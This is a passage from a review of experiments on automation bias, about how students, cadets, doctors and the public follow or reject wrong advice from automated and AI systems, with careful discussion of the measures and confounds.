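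Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and lessons about AI may explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public. The comparison can't establish this, because the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were more familiar, and the cadets all attended one selective American institution. Background in AI also did not predict errors in the regression, which counts against knowledge of AI as the explanation. Cadets did respond more sensibly to the description of the adviser. They switched nearly twice as often when they read that it had been extensively tested as when they read that testing was still under way, while the description made almost no difference to the public.

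### Changing how people respond

Making people accountable helped in the experiment by Skitka's group mentioned earlier, but it had no significant effect when Mosier and colleagues tried it with pilots. Professional pilots may already feel so accountable that an experimenter can add little.

Skitka tried several other remedies with 144 students, who flew alone or in pairs. Students with the usual instructions followed 3.84 of six wrong prompts on average. Those told to verify every prompt followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. Another group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, and followed only 2.59. Neither adding the word "Verify" to each prompt nor adding a second crew member had a detectable effect.

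None of these measures reduced omission errors. People may find a warning about automation bias harder to apply when a prompt is missing than when it is wrong, because a missing prompt gives them no moment at which to check.

The effect of time pressure is harder to assess. In the aircraft experiment, AI advice caused about 3.5 percentage points more switching in the harder rounds. Those rounds allowed less time, but they also completely hid one of the aircraft's identifying features and always came last. Any of these differences could explain the extra switching. Following advice may also be sensible when a feature is hidden, because participants can't check the answer themselves.

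Explanations do not reliably help people reject wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues, citing Romeo and Conti's review, write that the most effective designs get people to think critically about the output and check it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or mentally demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Seeing a system fail can make people follow it less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. In the oil-drilling game run by Solans and colleagues, players learned how much oil a square held as soon as they drilled it. Over 75 choices, they followed accurate aids more closely than inaccurate ones, and the researchers found neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion. Many workplaces lack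 such quick feedback; a school board, for example, never learns how a dismissed teacher would have performed.

Some of the clearest evidence is for asking people to make their own judgment before they see the advice. In Yan's experiment, student teachers read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One scenario described a student who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the set work. The misleading recommendation was to call on students at random, on the grounds that the student's silence showed a lack of engagement.

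Judging a scenario before seeing the advice made students less likely to copy misleading recommendations. It also raised the share of fully correct answers in the scenarios with misleading advice from 37.3% to 53.5%. Students who judged first did about as well in these scenarios as a group without AI, while those who saw the advice first did worse. But students who judged first were no better at sensing when they were wrong. Their average confidence in wrong answers was 63%, compared with 65% for the students who saw the advice first.

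Judging first might also make people keep a wrong answer when the advice is right. In those scenarios, 65.2% of students who judged first answered correctly, compared with 66.2% of those who saw the advice first. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate loss of accuracy from judging first.

### Why people both over-rely and under-rely

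The experiments produced very different levels of adherence to wrong or contested advice.

| Experiment | Other evidence | How often the advice was wrong | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | Gauges and a map, while steering | 12 of 100 events, including missed ones | 65% of wrong instructions |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | Written evaluation beside the score | No correct answer; score and evaluation always conflicted | 5–12% of algorithmic scores |
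| Kahn and colleagues | Picture guide, with seconds to decide | Half of the time | 8% of wrong advice (cadets), 18% (public) |
| Yan | Written classroom scenario | Half of the time | 26% of wrong advice copied in full (judged first), 47% (saw advice first) |

The effort needed to check the advice is probably part of the explanation. In the flight task, students had to turn their attention from steering to check whether a prompt was right. The school board members saw the conflicting evaluation in the same table as the score, so it was hard to miss. They also made only one decision, so they had no time to form a habit of following the score.

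Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that experience also matters. Pilots and doctors have worked with reliable automation for years, whereas few participants in their study knew much about algorithms in government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect officials to defer more as they repeatedly use accurate systems. But Skitka's students had only ten minutes of practice before the test flights, so people can over-rely on a system without long experience of it. A run of correct prompts during the flights may have been enough to make the students over-rely on the system.

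An error can have the opposite effect. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who had seen a model make forecasts were less willing to use it. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, cite research showing that people penalise algorithms more than human advisers for mistakes. They expect accountability to strengthen this effect, because people who must answer for a decision look more critically at an adviser's record. People could therefore rely too much on a system that is right 95% of the time if they remember its successes, but avoid it if they have just seen it fail.

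Horowitz and Kahn note from earlier research that higher stakes may also make people more cautious about algorithms. Dismissing a well-regarded teacher feels unfair even in a made-up case, while pressing a button unnecessarily in a flight game does no harm. But nearly all the pilots obeyed the false fire warning, so high stakes do not always have this effect. None of these experiments varied effort, error rate and stakes together, so the relative importance of each is uncertain.

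### Frequent errors, low stakes and no way to opt out

Half of the advice was wrong in both Yan's experiment and the aircraft experiments, far more than most organisations would tolerate. Such a high error rate can exaggerate the value of a remedy. Across all 12 of Yan's scenarios, judging first raised accuracy from 51.8% to 59.4%. If only a tenth of the recommendations had been wrong and students had responded to each kind in the same way, accuracy would have risen from 63.3% to 64.0%. Below an error rate of about 6%, judging first would slightly reduce accuracy, if the small loss seen when the advice was right is real. People might trust a more accurate system more, which would make judging first more valuable than these estimates.

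Participants also had little to lose. The flight students were earning course credit, and no teacher actually lost her job. Low stakes could make adherence in the laboratory too high, because people may not bother to check advice, or too low, because they can overrule a good recommendation without consequences. The experiments can't show which effect is larger.

Participants also could not choose to work without the advice. Skitka's students had no way to turn the monitor off, but real pilots can often fly manually. Aviation Today suggests that pilots who do this to keep up their skills are also likely to supervise the computer better when it is on. If so, the pilots who use the computer most also tend to follow it most closely, and a laboratory figure for adherence would be too low for ordinary flights.

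## Experiments with doctors

Doctors know far more about their work than students know about flying, so they should be better at noticing bad advice. Most experiments that test this use invented patients or old scans. Like the experiments with students, they show every participant the recommendation.

In a 2012 review, Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt proposed measuring how often people change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues report that the rates in that review ranged from 6% to 11% across medical specialties. In an experiment Goddard's group published in 2014, 26 British general practitioners prescribed for 20 invented patients, saw computer advice that was wrong for six of the patients, and could then change their prescriptions. The doctors changed a right prescription to a wrong one in 5.2% of all cases and a wrong one to a right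 one in 13.1%, so the advice corrected more errors than it caused.

### Tumour cells against the clock

Rosbach and colleagues applied the same measure in their tumour cell study. Each expert judged 20 images, first alone and later with an AI's estimate. The 25% threshold for a right answer was the minimum share of tumour cells that a DNA test needs. The AI was a working model, so its mistakes were real, and it was highly accurate on about half of the images. For half of the images in each round, a 10-second countdown ran on the screen.

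The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Harmful switches occurred in 19 of the 280 estimates in each condition. Rosbach and colleagues argue that time pressure made these switches more serious, because the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. But each of these two averages comes from only 19 widely scattered estimates, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

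The evidence that hurried pathologists gave the AI more weight is better. In the regression described earlier, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, while the pathologist's own first estimate had a weight of 0.57 without it and 0.50 with it. A countdown only roughly imitates a busy laboratory, where the pressure comes from the number of samples waiting.

### Wrong suggestions on scans

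Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, report an apparently much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying findings in breast images. For each mammogram, they saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system seem reliable, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

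Radiologists can also make mistakes when the AI flags nothing. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Because the experiment compared aided with unaided readings, it is good evidence of omission errors, although the group was small.

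Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, studied whether AI feedback changed the minds of 40 radiographers, who take X-rays and sometimes interpret them, and 54 radiography students. Each participant looked for abnormalities in three examinations of the arm or hand from a set of 21. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, followed by its verdict and its confidence as a percentage. The AI had performed well on its original test data, but it was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations and gave one of its wrong verdicts with 99.3% confidence.

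When the AI was right, participants' average accuracy rose from 49.2% before any feedback to 62.6% after they saw its verdict. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 62.3% to 57.5%. The heatmap alone seems to have misled participants on examinations with an abnormality. Their accuracy on these dropped from 65.9% to 57.6% after they saw the heatmap, then rose to 72.4% after they saw the verdict.

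### When patients' recoveries contradict the system

Doctors in practice often learn how their patients fare, which could expose a system's mistakes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians learn from such evidence. They invented a disease and a drug, and told 105 physicians that an AI had classified each of 60 patients as having high or low sensitivity to the drug. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels did not predict whether the drug would help, because 70% of patients in each group recovered with it and 20% without it.

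The physicians treated 89% of the "high sensitivity" patients and 56% of the "low sensitivity" ones. Withholding the drug from the other 44% of the "low sensitivity" group would have kept about 7 of its 30 patients from recovering. They also rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

In a second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the first group and 37% of the second. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, respectively, although the correct rating was zero.

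The differences between the two groups of patients are good evidence that the labels influenced the physicians. Believing that a useless drug works is a separate mistake, which people may make without any AI. The ratings for "high sensitivity" patients, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have reported that figure without considering how many patients recovered untreated.

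The physicians could reasonably trust the labels at first, since they knew nothing else about the patients. The evidence they later saw against the labels was weaker than it may seem. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. In samples this small, the recovery rates of two identical groups often differ by 10 or 15 percentage points, so some physicians would have seen results that seemed to confirm the labels.

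The experiments also can't show whether physicians would have trusted a colleague's labels less. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

### Flawed advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which included evaluating its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

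Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These averages cover all six cases, but only three had planted errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, scores on the flawed cases were 23 to 28 points lower.

Sánchez points out that the trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show how much the training helped. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed recommendations are worse than none. Because the physicians chose whether to consult the chatbot, the difference in scores reflects both how often they consulted it and how closely they followed it.

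### What each rate counts

Rosbach's 7% and Dratsch's fall from 80% to 20% are not directly comparable as levels of automation bias because they measure different things. The 7% is a share of all AI-assisted estimates, including many that could not have produced a harmful switch because the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong. The 20% is the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong, and their mistakes on the rest may have had other causes than the suggestion.

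| Study | Result | Denominator | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goddard's group | 5% changed from right to wrong | All prescriptions | Same doctor's first prescription |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 7% changed from right to wrong | All AI-assisted estimates | Same expert's estimate two weeks earlier |
| Hedman and colleagues | 54% changed from right to wrong | Right first diagnoses that met wrong advice | Same person's first diagnosis |
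| Dratsch and colleagues | 20% correct (inexperienced readers) | Mammograms with a wrong suggestion | 80% on mammograms with a right suggestion |
| Taib and colleagues | 39% found | Cancers the AI missed | 71% by the same readers unaided |
| Rainey and colleagues | 58% correct | Examinations the AI got wrong | 62% before any AI feedback |
| Vinas and colleagues | 56% treated (useful drug), 37% (useless drug) | Patients labelled "low sensitivity" | 89% and 78% of patients labelled "high sensitivity" |
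| Qazi and colleagues | 73% average score | All six cases, three with flawed advice | 85% among physicians with sound advice |

In the mammogram experiment, harmful switching accounted for at most about 24% of inexperienced radiologists' ratings of the last 40 mammograms. Wrong suggestions accompanied 12 of the 40, and these radiologists misrated about 80% of those 12. They might have misrated some of them without the suggestions too. If they would have rated 80% of the 12 correctly on their own, the suggestions caused mistakes in 18% of the 40 ratings. If they would have rated only 40% correctly, the figure is 6%, about the same as in the pathology study.

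In the eardrum experiment by Hedman and colleagues, participants who saw the AI's suggestions were right 83% of the time when the suggestion was right and 25% when it was wrong. This gap of 58 percentage points is almost as large as Dratsch's, but part of it existed before participants saw any suggestion. Unaided, they were right on 67% of the pictures that later came with a right suggestion and 41% of those that came with a wrong one. The wrong suggestions therefore lowered accuracy by 16 points, which can only be calculated from the unaided answers.

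AI sometimes gives wrong advice on the cases that people find easier. Before seeing the AI's verdicts, Rainey's participants were more accurate on the examinations that the AI got wrong (62%) than on those it got right (49%). Afterwards, the two figures were only five percentage points apart. A researcher who recorded only the final answers would have concluded that the AI hardly influenced the participants.

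The definition of a mistake also differs between the pathology and mammogram experiments. A pathologist who raised an estimate from 60% to 90% because of the AI had not made a mistake, even if the true figure was 60%, since both figures are above the 25% threshold. A radiologist's rating was wrong if it was off by even one category.

### Doctors who follow too little

Other experiments suggest that doctors don't follow AI closely enough. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, although seeing the patient's clinical history did improve their diagnoses. The researchers conclude that it is usually best to assign a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own information better. Küper and colleagues also found that the 223 dermatologists in their experiment relied little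 on AI.

A published *Reply to* Rosenbacke and colleagues examines 359 cases in which a physician was wrong and the AI was right. Physicians still ended up with the wrong diagnosis in 170 of these cases when they saw only the AI's answer, and in 160, or almost half, when they also saw an explanation.

Doctors can find it just as hard to benefit from language models. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not test why the physicians gained so little from the model, but they may have written poor prompts or dismissed good answers.

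The same people can follow AI too little and still accept its mistakes. In 1,530 cases, Hedman's participants were wrong at first and then saw a correct suggestion. They corrected themselves in 784 of these cases, or 51%. When they were right at first and the suggestion was wrong, they gave up their diagnosis slightly more often, in 54% of cases. If they had accepted every suggestion, they would have been right 86% of the time instead of 75%, so by the rational baseline they followed the AI too little.

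The rates may have been similar partly because the pictures with wrong suggestions were difficult. Some participants had probably guessed the right diagnosis and had little confidence in it. Only three pictures had wrong suggestions, so another set might have given a quite different result.

### Does experience protect doctors?

In most of these experiments, less experienced people followed the system more closely. Goddard's group found that less experienced general practitioners changed more prescriptions. In the pathology study, the reliance score (from 0 to 1) fell by about 0.06 with each step up in experience, from under five years to over fifteen. In Rainey's study, 33% of students and 19% of qualified radiographers reported changing their minds after seeing the AI's output.

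*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares nine readers of brain scans by level of experience. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For moderately experienced readers it fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each figure comes from 30 readings.

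Dratsch's very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong. There were only five of them, with more than 15 years' experience on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They may also have done better because they would have rated those mammograms more accurately without any suggestion, rather than because they deferred less. Better evidence that they deferred less is that suggestions that overstated the category raised inexperienced radiologists' ratings significantly more than theirs.

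Hedman's experiment lets us separate skill from resistance to bad advice. On the three pictures with wrong suggestions, physicians with at least 11 years of experience went from 56% right to 36%, and medical students went from 35% to 17%. The experienced physicians finished ahead because they had started ahead. Their score fell slightly more than the students' did, but they also had more right answers to lose. Hedman's ratios imply that experience gave modest protection, with the experienced physicians giving up about 47% of their right diagnoses after a wrong suggestion, compared with about 55% for physicians with five years of experience or less.

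Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, report a more extreme result from 21 clinicians who reviewed children's records. Trainees were never right when the AI's suggestion was wrong, while clinicians who had finished their training were right 67% of the time. The exact percentages are unreliable because the clinicians made only 42 decisions with the AI in total, few of them with a wrong suggestion.

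In the *Reply to* Rosenbacke and colleagues, even the best doctors made more wrong diagnoses with AI (38) than without it (26). If the researchers picked these doctors by their unaided scores, some of the increase is probably due to chance, because people who do unusually well on one test tend to do less well on the next.

Beginners may also be sensible to follow the AI more closely, since Hedman's medical students were right 64% of the time on their own and the AI was right 86%. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that experienced pathologists may instead reject accurate advice. Hedman's experienced physicians showed no sign of this. When the suggestions were right, the physicians' accuracy rose from 71% to 87%, slightly more than the students' rise from 69% to 83%.

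### Stated trust and actual behaviour

Doctors' stated trust in a system poorly predicts whether they will follow it. In their first experiment, Vinas and colleagues asked physicians how reliable the AI's classification had been and surveyed their attitudes to AI. Neither the ratings nor the attitudes had a significant effect on how often physicians gave the drug to each kind of patient. Goddard's group did find that doctors who trusted the specific system they were using switched more often, but general trust in such systems made no clear difference.

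In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and 9 physicians to accept or reject AI recommendations for 21 invented patients and to rate their trust in each recommendation. On a seven-point scale, participants trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than correct ones. They still accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%), and they rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones (16%).

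This may be partly because a small drop in trust does not always change a yes-or-no decision. A nurse whose trust falls from 6 to 5 may still accept the recommendation. Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so the true acceptance rate may be slightly higher. The participants did not make their own diagnoses first, so it is unclear how many of the 374 mistakes they would have made without the AI.

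Confidence is not a reliable warning sign either, because it does not always fall when wrong advice makes doctors less accurate. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study, general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing invented AI output. When the output was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, but the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. Hedman's participants rated their confidence at an average of 3.2 out of 6 both before and after a wrong suggestion, although their accuracy fell from 41% to 25%.

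Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists who were more confident in an estimate made with the AI tended to rely on it more. This could mean that confidence leads people to rely on the AI, or that adopting the AI's answer makes them more confident. Greater confidence in the first, unaided estimate was weakly associated with less reliance.

Trust in AI can fall quickly. Rainey's participants rated their trust in AI from 0 to 5 before and after the experiment. After three examinations with an unreliable AI, the average dropped from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers.

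### From test cases to patients

Doctors who know that researchers will mark their answers may be more careful than usual, but low stakes can make them less careful. Rosbach and colleagues think the pathologists in their experiment may have been less diligent than they are at work. About 43% of Rainey's participants read the X-rays on a mobile phone, which may partly explain their low accuracy.

Experimenters also remove information that a doctor could use to catch a mistake. Hedman's participants had 30 seconds to look at each still picture, and every picture came with the same description of a one-year-old boy with earache. In a clinic, they could have checked for fluid behind the eardrum by testing whether it moved. Doctors might reject more wrong suggestions if they had time to collect more evidence of their own.

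Illness is often much more common in experiments than in practice. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, gave radiologists a set of mammograms, half of which showed cancer. In a Swedish screening trial that Sánchez describes, standard reading found cancer in 5 of every 1,000 women. Radiologists therefore have better reason to believe a flag in an experiment like the first than in actual screening.

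Wrong advice is also more common in experiments than in clinical use. It made up 14% of the suggestions in Hedman's experiment, 30% in the main part of Dratsch's and 43% of the verdicts in Rainey's. Sánchez notes that Dratsch's rate far exceeds that of systems in clinical use. The error rate strongly affects how helpful the AI appears. Right suggestions raised the accuracy of Hedman's participants by 16 points, and wrong ones lowered it by the same amount. If those effects stayed the same, an AI that was wrong 30% of the time would have raised overall accuracy by about 6 points, and one that was wrong 5% of the time would have raised it by about 14.

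Those responses might change, because people tend to check a more accurate system less. The 10 correct suggestions at the start of Dratsch's experiment may have led radiologists to check less, but the 12 wrong ones that followed could also have made some of them more cautious.

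## Experiments in which people choose whether to consult the system

The scores in Qazi's trial of physicians with a chatbot reflected usage and adherence together. An experimenter can separate the two by putting the advice behind a button and recording every click. The clicks show usage, and what people do after clicking shows how they respond to the advice.

It also helps to randomize whether the advice is right. People can't know before they click which kind they will get, so those who open right advice and those who open wrong advice should be alike on average. A group with no button shows how well people do on their own.

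### Reasoning questions with an optional chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind with 1,372 participants. Each participant answered seven reasoning questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

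Participants could open a chatbot beside each question, ask it anything and then give whatever answer they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 did not. Those without it answered 45.8% of the questions correctly.

| First experiment | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
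|---|---|---|
| Questions on which people opened the chatbot | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Chatbot's answer followed, once opened | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Correct answers, all questions | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Difference from the group without a chatbot | +25.2 points | −14.3 points |
| Difference divided by usage | +46 points | −27 points |

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. But the follow rates only measure how often people's answers matched the AI's, and the AI's wrong answers were ones people tend to think of anyway. Someone who had already settled on ten cents before opening the chatbot and reading "ten cents" would count as having surrendered.

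The earlier formula for comparing groups can correct for this, with the group without a chatbot as the baseline. If the people who opened the chatbot would otherwise have been right 45.8% of the time, their adherence to right answers was about 87%. The estimate for wrong answers depends on how many of them would have made the same mistake alone. At most 54.2% would have, which puts adherence between 56% and 80%. The questions are designed to elicit that mistake, so the true figure is probably near 56%.

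### Effects per consulted question

The last row of the table shows the effect of access divided by the usage rate. This calculation assumes that random assignment made the two groups comparable and that access to the chatbot has no effect when people don't open it. The second assumption would be false if people thought less hard about a question because they knew they could ask for help.

Converting these differences into accuracy on the consulted questions also requires assuming that people who consulted the chatbot would otherwise have scored like the rest. Their accuracy would then be about 92% when the chatbot was right (45.8 + 46) and 19% when it was wrong (45.8 − 27). The follow rates provide a check, because everyone who followed a right answer was correct, and only people who rejected a wrong answer could be correct. Accuracy must therefore have been at least 92.7% when the chatbot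 was right and at most 20.2% when it was wrong. These limits are close to the calculated figures, so in this experiment the people who consulted do not seem to have been much better or worse than the rest at the questions they asked about.

Although the chatbot was wrong about half of the time, access to it raised average accuracy from 45.8% to about 51%. If people responded in the same way to a chatbot with a different error rate, access would help as long as the chatbot was right on more than 36% of questions. The threshold is this low partly because many people who followed the chatbot's wrong answers would have made the same mistakes without it. Participants with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%).

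### Time limits, rewards and trust

In the second experiment, 485 people could use the chatbot for six of the seven questions, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per question. The time limit hardly changed how often people used the chatbot (49.9% with the limit and 53.9% without) or how often they followed its wrong answers (72.3% and 74.6%). They followed its right answers less often under the limit (67.4% compared with 80.3%), perhaps because some opened the chatbot and then ran out of time.

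The time limit had a clearer effect on what people did after rejecting a wrong answer. Across the three experiments, people who had opened a wrong answer rejected it and answered correctly in 19.7% of cases, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly in 7.1%. Under time pressure, these figures were 6.2% and 13.8%. An override rate would not show this change, because every rejection of a wrong answer counts as a success, even if the person's own answer is also wrong.

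The third experiment, with 450 people, tested rewards and feedback together. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They followed 57.7% of the chatbot's wrong answers that they opened, compared with 80.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the right ones (92.2% compared with 87.6%). The feedback may have mattered as much as the money, since participants could learn from it that the chatbot was often wrong.

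Participants with rewards and feedback followed fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers, but a comparison with unaided accuracy shows no sign that a wrong chatbot harmed them less. Each participant also answered one question without the chatbot. The control group got 42.4% of these right, and the group with rewards and feedback got 64.2%. When the chatbot was wrong, accuracy was 30.7% in the control group and 45.5% in the other group. Access to a wrong chatbot therefore lowered accuracy by 12 points without rewards and feedback and by 19 points with them. People who were trying harder had more correct answers of their own to lose. The increase from 12 to 19 could be due to chance, because the unaided figures rest on one question per person.

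The two groups may also have opened the chatbot at different rates. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) provides better evidence on how rewards affect usage. The researchers asked people about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and offered optional AI advice that was almost always wrong. In one experiment, participants requested it on 91% of questions when nothing was at stake and on 82% when they could win or lose ten cents per question. In the next experiment, which added a reminder of the stakes to every question, the rates were 88% and 76%.

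Stakes seem to have lowered adherence as well. In another experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues displayed the advice automatically instead of letting participants choose whether to ask for it. Stakes still raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14% among people shown the advice, but made no difference among people without AI. Participants could also decline to answer. Without stakes, they declined on 35% of questions when they had no AI, but on only 1% when the advice appeared. Wrong advice can therefore lead people to give a wrong answer when they would otherwise have declined to answer or answered correctly.

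People who trusted AI more tended to use it more and follow it more closely. In the first experiment by Shaw and Nave, a one-standard-deviation increase in trust was associated with 1.6 times the odds of opening the chatbot and 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. Participants rated their trust after answering the questions, so finding the chatbot useful may have raised their ratings.

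People with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, were much less likely to follow a wrong answer once they had opened the chatbot. They opened it only slightly less often, and that difference could be due to chance. In the second experiment, fluid intelligence predicted neither how often people opened the chatbot nor how often they followed its answers. However, that analysis combined right and wrong answers, and good reasoners may follow more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones.

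### Making the advice harder to reach

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, tested how people behave when getting advice takes effort. As a university course assignment, 69 participants played a city manager forecasting quantities such as the number of applications for a grant. After making a first forecast, they saw a recommendation from "enterprise AI", described as the city's own system. In ten rounds, they could also get one from "personal AI", described as an outside assistant, by typing a code within a time limit.

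| Code | Tried to get the advice | Got it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 characters, 10 seconds | 53.6% | 50.7% |
| 6 characters, 10 seconds | 49.3% | 43.5% |
| 8 characters, 10 seconds | 45.7% | 39.9% |
| 10 characters, 10 seconds | 42.8% | 29.7% |
| 10 characters, 8 seconds | 42.0% | 19.6% |

Averaged over the two time limits, people consulted the system in 50.7% of rounds with the shortest code and 24.6% with the longest. More than half of this fall came from people who tried to consult it and failed. The share who tried fell by only 11 points, so longer codes discouraged people much less than one would infer from the consultation rates alone. The codes always became longer as the game went on, so boredom or differences between the tasks may also explain part of the decline.

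Usage differed greatly between people. Twenty of the 69 never obtained the personal AI's advice in the ten rounds, and three obtained it every time. In the two rounds with the shortest code, the average usage rate was 51%, but 28 people never obtained the advice, 29 obtained it both times, and only 12 obtained it exactly once. If everyone had been equally likely to obtain it in those rounds, about 34 people would have done so exactly once.

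Liu and Sinchaisri measured the weight of advice in other rounds, where recommendations appeared automatically. When participants saw advice from only one source, its estimated weight was 0.55 for personal AI, 0.65 for enterprise AI and 0.55 for a human expert. When both AI recommendations appeared, participants gave a weight of 0.28 to personal AI, 0.37 to enterprise AI and 0.35 to their own first forecast.

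Uncertainty about usage can cause errors, because an adviser doesn't know whether people will also consult another system. Suppose the right forecast is 500 and a chatbot will predict 600. Employees who consult both the chatbot and their company's system average the two figures, and the others adopt the company's figure. If everyone consults the chatbot, the company can recommend 400, and the average will be right. If nobody does, it can recommend 500. If half do, the best single recommendation in Liu and Sinchaisri's model is 480. Employees who use only the company's system then forecast 480, and those who consult both forecast 540. When employees weight the two figures equally, as here, the remaining error is largest if two thirds of them consult the chatbot.

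The researchers tried a simpler version of this counteraction in the game. The average error fell from 30.3 to 24.9, but the difference could easily be due to chance. One reason it did not work better may be that participants also kept part of their first forecast.

Waiting can discourage use, much as typing can. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), some people who faced a timed lockout from a chatbot relied less on its response. One said of the lockout, "I just wrote it myself." The paper suggests that people began to consider whether another request was worth making because it now seemed to have a drawback.

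### Asking about a video instead of watching it

The effort of checking the evidence also matters. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) gave 917 people three rounds of three questions about online videos, such as how many suspects in the 2025 Louvre robbery faced preliminary charges. One group had only the videos. The others could also ask an AI assistant that had processed the videos. For some of these people, the assistant was right more than 90% of the time in the first two rounds, then gave plausible wrong answers in the third.

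Among people who had an assistant, usage rose from 61% of questions in the first round to 72% in the third. The share of questions on which they asked the assistant without opening a video rose from 32% to 48%. In the third round, people consulted the misleading assistant about as often (73%) as the helpful one (70%).

Some people did become suspicious. With short videos, people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant passage for 15.7% of questions when the assistant was misleading and 7.9% when it was helpful. With long videos, the figures were 13.8% and 9.9%. Average confidence was about 4.5 out of 5 in every group.

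When people with the misleading assistant had not watched the relevant passage, they answered only about 20% of questions correctly, about 30 percentage points lower than people in the videos-only group who had not watched it either. Among people who had watched the passage, the misleading assistant lowered accuracy by only 5 to 9 points. Watching probably protects people, but these comparisons may exaggerate how much. People watched the relevant passage for 75% of questions without an assistant and about 45% with one, and those who still watched may have been unusually careful.

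Comparing everyone in each group avoids this problem. For long videos, the published percentages imply that about 75% of answers were right in the videos-only group and roughly 42% in the group with the misleading assistant. Dividing the 33-point difference by the 78% usage rate gives an accuracy loss of about 42 points on questions where people consulted the assistant. This is larger than the 27-point loss on the reasoning questions, partly because people would have answered more of the video questions correctly on their own.

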